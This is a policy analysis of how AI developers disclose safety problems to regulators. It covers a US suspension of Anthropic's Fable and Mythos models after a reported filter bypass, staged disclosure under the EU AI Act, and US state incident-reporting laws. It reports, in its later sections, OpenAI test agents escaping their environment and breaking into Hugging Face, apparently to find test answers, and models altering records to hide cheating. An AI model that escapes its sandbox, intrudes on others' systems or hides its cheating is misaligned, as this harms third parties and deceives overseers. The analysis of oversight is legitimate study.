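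The bypass also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. That model already ran with fewer safeguards for chosen partners, so a way past Fable's filters did not make it more dangerous. Fear of diversion to foreign intelligence services fits the dispute over Glasswing's partners better than the bypass does. Amazon's report may have given some officials an opportunity to impose controls they already wanted.

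### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter as crediting "significant progress", but he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned to the public the next day.

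Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints about restricted coding tasks and censored answers to basic biology questions. If Anthropic's comparisons are right, the new filter added very little safety, because an attacker could use a weaker model instead.

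### Whether it was holdup

Part of the case resembles holdup. Anthropic had launched a product that would be very costly to withdraw. Anthropic says the government had taken part in the testing and let the launch go ahead. The government then reversed its position. With both models offline, Anthropic had little bargaining power, and Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that the company had promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases.

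But Amazon, not Anthropic, reported the weakness that led to the order. It did so after the release, and could have done so even if Anthropic had told the government nothing beforehand. The partner list is a closer example of disclosure leading to restrictions, since Anthropic itself disclosed the extra names and they seem to have strengthened the case for export controls. Still, officials had fair grounds to respond, because they had approved 111 organisations and then learned of 50 more.

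There was also no agreed rule for judging the order. Anthropic would never have accepted a rule that any bypass leads to suspension, since it expected people to find some. It might well have accepted suspension for a bypass that gave attackers abilities they couldn't get from other models. Fable would have passed under that rule according to Anthropic's own tests, but officials could not have checked that in an afternoon. A rule allowing a pause of a few days for joint testing would have addressed their uncertainty with much less disruption than an 18-day suspension.

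### Saying less or sharing earlier

A developer might learn from this that governments overreact and that it should tell them as little as possible. It might also learn that officials will hear about its weaknesses anyway, so it should tell them first. Which lesson applies depends on the information.

In the one-shot disclosure game, a developer that shares information gains 3 if the regulator treats it fairly and loses 5 if not, so it shares only if it thinks the chance of fair treatment is above five in eight. If there is also a one in two chance that an outsider reports the same information, and the regulator then imposes a restriction that makes the developer lose 5, the expected payoff from silence falls from 0 to −2.5. The developer then shares if it thinks the chance of fair treatment is above five in sixteen.

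But a sudden suspension also makes the regulator look less fair. A developer that thought the regulator had a 70 per cent chance of being fair would have shared everything. If it lowers that estimate to 40 per cent, it will share only information that outsiders have more than a 36 per cent chance of reporting. Weaknesses in a public model may well exceed that threshold, because anyone with an account can look for them. Training plans, internal uses of a model and safety spending are probably below it.

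The calculation assumes that early disclosure protects the developer if an outsider later reports the same weakness. If the regulator would restrict the model anyway, disclosing early is again worthwhile only if the chance of fair treatment is above five in eight, however likely an outside report is. Anthropic's experience makes this a real concern. Anthropic says it let the government test Fable's safeguards and warned publicly that they were imperfect, but the model was still suspended. A safe harbour for weaknesses that a developer has already reported would restore the incentive to report them early.

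Anthropic's public response was to promise more. On 30 June it made four commitments:

- to give government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with its own staff helping the testers
- to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards for testing
- to provide teams and computing for joint research
- to work with the government and other developers towards a common voluntary standard

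The second commitment deals directly with what went wrong in June, when Amazon reached officials first. But Anthropic announced all four commitments on the day the controls ended, so it may have made them partly in exchange for getting its models back. They contain few figures or deadlines, so it will be hard to tell whether the company keeps them. They also leave out how the company uses its models internally, which outsiders are unlikely to report.

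In the following days, Anthropic also published a detailed list of the cyber requests that Fable's filters should and should not block, and opened a programme for researchers to report ways to bypass the filters. The programme makes Anthropic more likely to learn of a weakness before the government does, but officials benefit only if the company passes the reports on.

At least one rival also showed the government its models early. Mayer Brown describes a developer, unnamed but evidently OpenAI, that announced on 26 June that it had done so before the staggered launch of its next models. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* suggests that the Fable case frightened OpenAI into staggering the launch. The developer called the arrangement a "short-term step", and Axios reports that OpenAI considered such reviews unsustainable, so its cooperation looks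 more like caution than trust.

The public evidence therefore favours earlier sharing. But it would look much the same if developers had also become less candid, because people notice when a company gives officials access to a model but not when it decides against writing something down.

### A scale for safeguard failures

Much of the dispute came down to how serious the bypass was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure it. On 30 June Anthropic proposed a scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

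- **Capability gain:** how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker learn the method?

The fuller July draft combines the four scores into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with no capability gain is level 0, however broad or easy it is. Reviewers may raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

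The baseline moves as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it first would have scored highly then, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the vulnerability.

If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's finding belongs at level 0. Anthropic had thus proposed a scale that would have favored it in its dispute with the government, which is a reason for others to check the scale but not to reject it. Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is a sensible way to measure the harm it adds, but it lets a careless developer lower the scores for jailbreaks of other developers' models, since a jailbreak adds little if attackers can get the same help from a poorly guarded rival. Safeguards can differ widely between developers. According to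 *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), testers found no universal jailbreak in the restored Fable 5 but hundreds across two rival models.

By November 2026 the industry had a similar draft but no settled standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, had published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which scores four very similar qualities from 0 to 3 and gives capability gain the most weight. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* could not confirm whether Anthropic had contributed. The forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

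Even with a settled scale, a developer would know how serious a failure was but not how the government would respond. Officials would have to commit to a response for each level, such as no restriction at level 0, joint testing within two days at level 2, and immediate suspension only at level 4. The two sides would also have to agree on who does the scoring, because a developer will tend to score low and a worried agency high. CAISI could do it, since it tested Fable's safeguards before and after the change, but its scores would make the government's response predictable only if the officials who can suspend a model agreed to follow them.

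## Disclosure by stages under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose in stages. Since August 2025, it has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

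The Act gives few dates. Most of the timetable comes from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

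### One model's timetable

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code decides on 1 February 2027 to train its first model above the Act's threshold, and releases the model on 1 September. On 4 October it learns that the model was involved in a serious cyberattack, and it resolves the incident on 30 November. The first deadline in the table comes from the Act and the others from the Code.

| Latest date | What the AI Office receives | What it mainly learns about |
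|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Notice that the model will pass the threshold | Scale of the model |
| 22 March | Safety framework | Planned safeguards, forecasts of capabilities |
| 1 September | Model report (22 September if the AI Office accepts a delay) | Test results, safeguards, internal use |
| 9 October | First incident report | What happened and who was harmed |
| 6 November | Interim incident report | Causes, as far as the developer knows them |
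| 29 January 2028 | Final incident report | Root cause and remedy |
| 1 March 2028 | Updated model report | Changes, and plans for the next six months |

### Before training ends

According to EY (2025), the threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the level in President Biden's order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the threshold, even if training has hardly begun. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of the Act's own explanation of the rule, gives the reason: a large training run takes considerable planning, and the developer has to reserve the computing in advance.

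The AI Office learns little from the notice except that a large model is coming. *Article 52*, the European Commission's official text of the procedure, requires the developer to show only that the model meets the threshold, and allows it to argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission has no deadline for answering. It can also classify a model that no developer has reported, and a developer whose model it designates on its own initiative must wait six months before asking it to reconsider.

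In its safety framework, the developer defines levels of risk for each type of danger, usually by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards needed at each level. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. That forecast would be as valuable to a rival as it is to a regulator. The developer must also explain in the framework whether governments influence its decision to release a model. For an American company, that influence may now include the secret federal review.

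The AI Office can judge the developer's later conduct against the framework. The developer benefits from setting this standard itself, before it has any results. Under the Code, the AI Office also treats plans for future models as subject to change, so a wrong forecast doesn't count as a broken commitment.

While the model is in training, the developer runs lighter evaluations at points it has chosen, for example after a set amount of computing or before more staff get access. The Code sets no date for sending these results to the AI Office. The Office normally receives them only in the model report, which in this example arrives more than five months after the framework. A developer with an older model on the market will already have a framework, so the notice may be the only document about the new model that the AI Office receives before release.

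### The model report

Before release, the developer carries out a full assessment. The Code suggests that evaluators usually need at least 20 business days for this, and outside evaluators must take part in most cases. The developer then gives the AI Office the model report, which contains all the results that bear on systemic risk, the developer's reasons for accepting that risk, and the conditions that would invalidate those reasons. The report also covers the model's use inside the company, including any use in developing or checking other models.

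The report contains less information about safety investments. It must describe every safeguard and its limits, as well as the evaluation teams' resources, including staff, time and computing. But neither the report nor the framework has to state the developer's total spending on safety. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of this part of the Code, explains that developers must give the people who manage risk adequate staff, money, information and computing, and must describe in the framework who holds which responsibility. The AI Office can therefore learn who is in charge of safety more easily than it can learn how much the company spends on it.

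To guard against selective disclosure, Samwald and colleagues require the developer to supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. If the model deceives its testers in one test run in a hundred, five random samples have only about a 5 per cent chance of including such a run, and it would take about 300 to raise the chance to 95 per cent. The AI Office can ask for a larger set. The developer must also hand over any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but the developer decides which runs meet that test.

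The report is due by the day of release, and the developer doesn't need permission to launch. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days later, provided the developer immediately submits an interim version that includes its reasons for accepting the risk. A record of candour can therefore help a company in a race to release by giving it up to three more weeks to finish the paperwork.

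This order largely removes one form of holdup. The AI Office cannot collect the report and then withhold approval, because no approval is required. But officials begin reading the detailed evidence when customers are already using the model. If they find something alarming, they have to restrict a product on sale, which costs the developer more than a delay before launch, as Anthropic found with Fable 5.

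The developer must update the report when something undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. If a planned change to the model would undermine those reasons, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it also sends a new version of the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a stronger one is less than a month away. Each version includes a general description of how the developer will build its next models and how they may differ. A company that releases models often therefore gives the AI Office regular previews of future models, so the exchange has no obvious last step.

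### Incidents

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights

The deadline for the first report runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The report covers what happened, which model was involved, who was harmed, and what the developer has done about it. It can also recommend what the authorities should do, which gives the developer an early chance to influence the response. If some facts are missing, the developer notes that and sends the report anyway, so it has little excuse for waiting until it fully understands the incident. The developer then sends an update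 every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report with the root cause within 60 days of resolving it.

A developer has more freedom over whether to call an event a serious incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the Act's definition for finished AI products and never adapted it to the models inside them. The definition covers serious harm to property, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, so an attack that damages only data might not count. The Code and the Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds the courts. *EU AI Act*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, also finds that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting incidents open, which gives developers some leeway. OpenAI reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office but did not report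 an incident in May.

The Code's signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This is weaker than a safe harbour. A report doesn't by itself lead to a fine, but the AI Office can still investigate the conduct the report describes.

### Confidentiality and its limits

Developers send the AI Office their frameworks and model reports unredacted, unless a national security law requires redactions. Article 78 of the Act protects confidential information, including trade secrets. The public sees much less. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk, omitting what it must to protect trade secrets. Developers publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only if the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken a safeguard.

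These rules protect developers less from other governments than from rivals or the press, because Article 78(5) lets European regulators share information with their American counterparts. After the Fable 5 suspension, an American developer might word its reports to European regulators with American officials in mind. The exception for national security laws can also keep information from European regulators. If American officials classify the result of their cyber benchmark, the developer may have to leave it out of its report to the AI Office.

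Regulators may also be able to use the information a developer submits against it for a long time. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, October 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. Companies under investigation would see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

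### What signatories gain

According to CSET, signatories to the Code get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. CSET calls this a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume a developer that follows the Code complies with the Act. The Code itself, however, states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and plans to focus on whether they follow the Code.

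The Commission also offered developers informal talks. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) describes the year between the duties taking effect and enforcement starting as time for developers to work with the AI Office on compliance. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, calls supervision in that period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

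Developers that joined these talks seem to have gained a modest but immediate benefit by avoiding formal requests. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the Commission had not sent its first formal safety questions to every developer, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent its copyright questions to companies that had stayed out of the informal talks.

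Meta refused to sign the Code. Its executive Joel Kaplan, quoted in The Express Tribune, argued that the Code creates "legal uncertainties" and goes "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta must still obey the Act, which requires it, for example, to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Code's fixed deadlines don't apply to it. It must also persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Meta therefore has more freedom in how it complies, but is less certain what will satisfy the regulator. Outsiders can't tell whether companies that didn't sign have faced more questions, because the Commission hasn't named the companies that received its first requests.

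### From invitations to powers

Until August 2026, the AI Office depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. In May, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*, the Commission's spokesman welcomed OpenAI's offer to open up its cyber tools and said that four or five meetings with Anthropic had not yet covered access. Agence Europe later reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

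According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, and require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. It can now also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

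A developer can therefore no longer lawfully threaten to stop disclosing, the threat that restrained the regulator in the instalment model. Procedural rules restrain the Commission instead. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission must send another before it can fine the company, Euractiv reports.

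According to Mätzler, the first requests went out on 24 August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported them on 26 August. The safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had contacted more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Some reports treat all of them as recipients of safety questions, but Euractiv and Mondaq give that number for the copyright requests.

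After OpenAI and Anthropic answered the Commission's questions, it sent them more, about AI agents that had escaped from test environments. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the new questions had gone out the previous Friday. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports her explanation that both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

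Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

### What compulsion leaves to the developer

A legal duty to disclose prevents a developer from staying completely silent, as it might otherwise do for fear of holdup. But the developer still decides how hard to look for problems, how to classify them and how much to explain. The threat of a fine affects those decisions only if officials can discover what the developer left out.

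An imagined developer has annual worldwide sales of €50 billion, a fifth of them in the EU, and can be fined at most €1.5 billion. If it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI Office will notice a thin report and impose that fine, sending one has an expected cost of €150 million. A one-month suspension in the EU would cost it about €830 million in sales. The thin report is therefore cheaper if a candid one would raise the chance of such a suspension by more than 18 percentage points. If the chance of being caught and fined were 50 per cent, that threshold would be 90 points.

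In this example, fivefold better detection has the same effect as a fivefold larger fine, and it also catches honest mistakes. Several civil society groups made a similar point in an open letter to EU leaders in November. In Uuk's summary, the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing and test results. That will require staff, and before the new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower tool and channels for complaints and for reports from companies that build on the models. These raise the chance that officials will hear about a problem from someone other than the developer, which gives the developer more reason to report it first.

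The planned proceedings could discourage companies from disclosing incidents. They may be fully justified, since the agents broke into other organisations' systems and Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents might show a failure to assess risks during internal research. But OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed those incidents, and Virkkunen said that other companies had had incidents too. If only the two companies that disclosed theirs face formal proceedings, the rest will probably interpret the definition of a serious incident more narrowly. The Commission could prevent much of this by stating which failure it is pursuing and showing that it would have pursued the same failure in a company that kept quiet.

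The Institute for Law & AI suggests a softer kind of safe harbour that needs no new law. The AI Office would announce that it will treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and will monitor rather than punish them. Developers would benefit from being candid, though the AI Office could easily withdraw the announcement. The policy would also need an exception for developers that repeatedly report the same preventable failure.

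The Code often requires safety measures that are "at least the state of the art", so a developer that reports a better safeguard may raise its own requirement. This is the ratchet effect again, and it gives developers another reason to disclose less.

### Predictable steps and early dangers

The best argument for the European design is that developers know years ahead which documents are due, when they are due and most of what they will contain. The Commission's early moves are fairly predictable too, since Virkkunen told reporters that the first step is always a request for information. More than three months passed between the first requests and the report of formal proceedings, whereas the American government suspended Fable 5 within about a day of hearing from Amazon. Fixed dates also make silence easier to interpret, because a developer that misses one cannot blame a breakdown in relations.

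The framework comes close to a rule agreed before anyone knows the results, which is the test suggested earlier for telling fair restrictions from holdup. The developer states in advance which capabilities would need which safeguards. If it then releases a model with those capabilities but without the safeguards, it has little reason to object when the Commission intervenes. But the Commission hasn't agreed to the framework merely by receiving it. The Code also doesn't specify what the AI Office will do when a model reaches a given level, so the developer knows much more about when it must report than about what will happen afterward.

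The opposing argument is that much of the danger arises between the framework and the model report. During those months the model gains its abilities, the company's staff start to use it, and testers run it with its safeguards off. A timetable that requires the most detailed disclosure on release day will also miss a model that was never meant for release, such as one of those behind the Hugging Face attack.

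It is unclear how far the Act applies to such a model. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the Institute for Law & AI considers it uncertain whether the Act applies to unreleased and purely internal models. The Institute also notes that some authors think a model bound for the European market must comply from the start of development, but that enforcement has to wait until launch.

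The Code already contains most of what an earlier disclosure step would need, since developers set their own risk levels and test for them during training. The AI Office could ask signatories to notify it within a few days when a test shows that a model has reached a new risk level. A short notice would be enough, with the details left for the model report. The notice would reach officials months before release, when extra safeguards are cheaper to add and restricting the model would not cut off any customers.

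If developers thought the notice might stop a training run, they would resist it, and could space their tests widely or set the levels high. The AI Office would have to check the test spacing and the levels when it received the framework. It would also have to commit to a limited first response, such as a meeting or a joint test, except when the results required action the same day.

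## Incident reports: American state laws and OpenAI in 2026

The developer may not be the only one who knows about an AI incident. A victim may have noticed, or an employee may be ready to speak up. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on when developers must report such incidents. OpenAI had two incidents in the summer of 2026 and disclosed one much faster than the other.

### What the three laws require

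The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, came first, and the other two laws repeat much of its wording. It covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

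A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The duty depends on a model's size, whether or not the model has been released, so it covers internal models that the European rules may miss. But the developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made, and how often it makes them depends largely on its own framework. The New York law has a similar duty, except that officials must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

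All developers above the computing threshold must report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- someone obtains or alters a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

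A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Public Act 0538 (originally SB 315) differ from SB 53 mainly in their deadlines and enforcement.

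| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
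| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Exempt from public-records requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protects employees who speak up | Yes | No | Yes |
| First official summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

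In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by delaying its conclusion. California's law refers only to "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for argument about when the period began.

The penalties are small for the largest companies. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but only large developers face penalties for failing to report.

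### Who else may see a report

The exemptions from public-records requests prevent journalists and rivals from getting the reports, but other officials can still receive them. California and Illinois can pass incident reports to the federal government. New York can pass both incident reports and the summaries about internal use to other government bodies. As with reports to the European AI Office, a developer therefore has to consider what the federal government might do with the information.

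California and Illinois protect employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An employer can't prevent or punish a warning from these employees to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In California, if an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. The Illinois Act has no such rule. New York's RAISE Act has no section protecting employees, though other state laws may help them.

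*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, says the California law doesn't protect organisations that evaluate models for a developer. This is a serious omission because outside testers often see dangerous behaviour before officials do, and a developer can stop hiring them.

### Audits in Illinois

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Under an earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer would hire an outside auditor each year from 2028 to check whether it had followed its framework and met its other transparency duties. The auditor would see unredacted documents, and the developer would publish a redacted copy of the audit report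 within 30 days of receiving it.

The bill partly addresses the problem of developers paying intermediaries. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor. The audit is also based mainly on the developer's own framework, so a vague framework makes it easier to pass.

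Audits could still improve incident reports. A company's framework must explain how it identifies and responds to critical incidents, so an auditor could ask to see the warnings staff received and how staff responded. A regulator that receives only a short incident report would not know which warnings to ask about.

### What applies now

At the end of 2026, only California's duties are in force. CalMatters (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the start date for both the published frameworks and employee protections. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

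No state has to publish a summary of incidents before 2027. Until then, the public-records exemption makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether developers have filed any reports. The summaries will combine the reports anonymously, so they may show how many incidents California reviewed but not which companies reported them.

Developers may eventually be able to follow a federal standard instead, if a state designates one that is at least roughly as strict. The standard can be a guidance document, so a developer that chose this route would break state law if it ignored otherwise voluntary federal advice. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that includes audits.

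### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. Agents in the tests escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test answers. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date | Event | Days from the start of the break-in |
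|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's staff to the tests, which they allow to continue | −14 |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system | −6 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is responsible | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives a third alert | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 |
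| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | 10 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 |

OpenAI was slow to make the connection, but once it had, it told the victim the same day and the public the next day. Its agents had already reached the internet without permission in May, and an internal team noticed some of this around the time it happened. After the alert of 5 July, staff took the compromised system offline, but the company resumed its cyber tests two days later.

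Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it said it had already done so. OpenAI also reported the attack to the European AI Office, but its public statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) mentions no notice to any government. Under the European Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, a first report would have been due by 25 July.

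OpenAI's first public account was incomplete in ways that favoured the company. It said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the unusual activity but didn't mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. The August report gave a fuller history. Based on that report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

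Some of the first account's omissions made OpenAI look worse. The account described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", which suggested that customers would soon use it. A week later, OpenAI said this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

### The Medicare portal

The other incident involved a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It happened in June, and OpenAI discovered it in August. The company told the Australian government on 10 September and admitted in October that its response had been "not good enough".

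At least 72 days passed between the incident and the notice. OpenAI took more than a month to discover the incident, then between 10 and 40 days to notify the government, depending on when in August it discovered it. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim less than a day after making the connection.

OpenAI would have missed a 72-hour deadline even if it had discovered the Medicare incident on 31 August. It would have met a 15-day deadline only if it had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. But the three state laws would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, because they require reports to American authorities and have no provisions on notifying victims.

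### Incidents that the definitions may miss

LawAI notes that SB 53 covers only certain types of catastrophic risk, and only harm above a high threshold. That threshold may exclude the Hugging Face attack. A cyberattack by agents that had escaped their developer's control is the type of event the law describes, but nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

That leaves deception as the only likely reason the law would have required a report. OpenAI found that the models involved sometimes tried to erase or alter records so that the company wouldn't notice they had cheated. OpenAI's better argument against having to report this is that cheating on a test doesn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It could also reply that the deception happened during a test designed to provoke hacking, but that seems weak because the test was meant to measure hacking skill,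 not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI. A court might rule for or against OpenAI, so a developer could decide in good faith not to report.

The same obstacle would apply to the Medicare incident, unless it injured someone, caused damage on that scale or involved a model deceiving OpenAI. LawAI therefore seems right that the definitions could miss serious events. It also notes that SB 53 doesn't require companies to tell the Office of Emergency Services about a danger that has not yet led to an incident. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July probably concerned a danger of this kind.

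If such discoveries did count, a 72-hour deadline starting on 5 July would have required a report to officials by 8 July, three days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Officials might not have understood the danger in three days, but someone outside the company could at least have asked why the tests had resumed.

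A broad definition that covered every attempt by a model to get round a restriction would give officials far too many reports to read. OpenAI says that some form of cheating on training tasks and tests occurs in all current frontier language models. A better rule would require a report whenever a model enters another organisation's systems without permission, whatever the damage. Developers could describe lesser attempts in their regular summaries of internal use.

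### Why the first notice came faster

OpenAI probably disclosed its involvement in large part because Hugging Face could have revealed it first. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its records contained the name of an OpenAI server, so it could have named OpenAI within days. If OpenAI had stayed silent, it would then have faced an accusation of concealment as well as the same bad press. OpenAI was under less pressure of this kind in the Medicare case if, as the dates suggest, it knew about the incident before the Australian government did.

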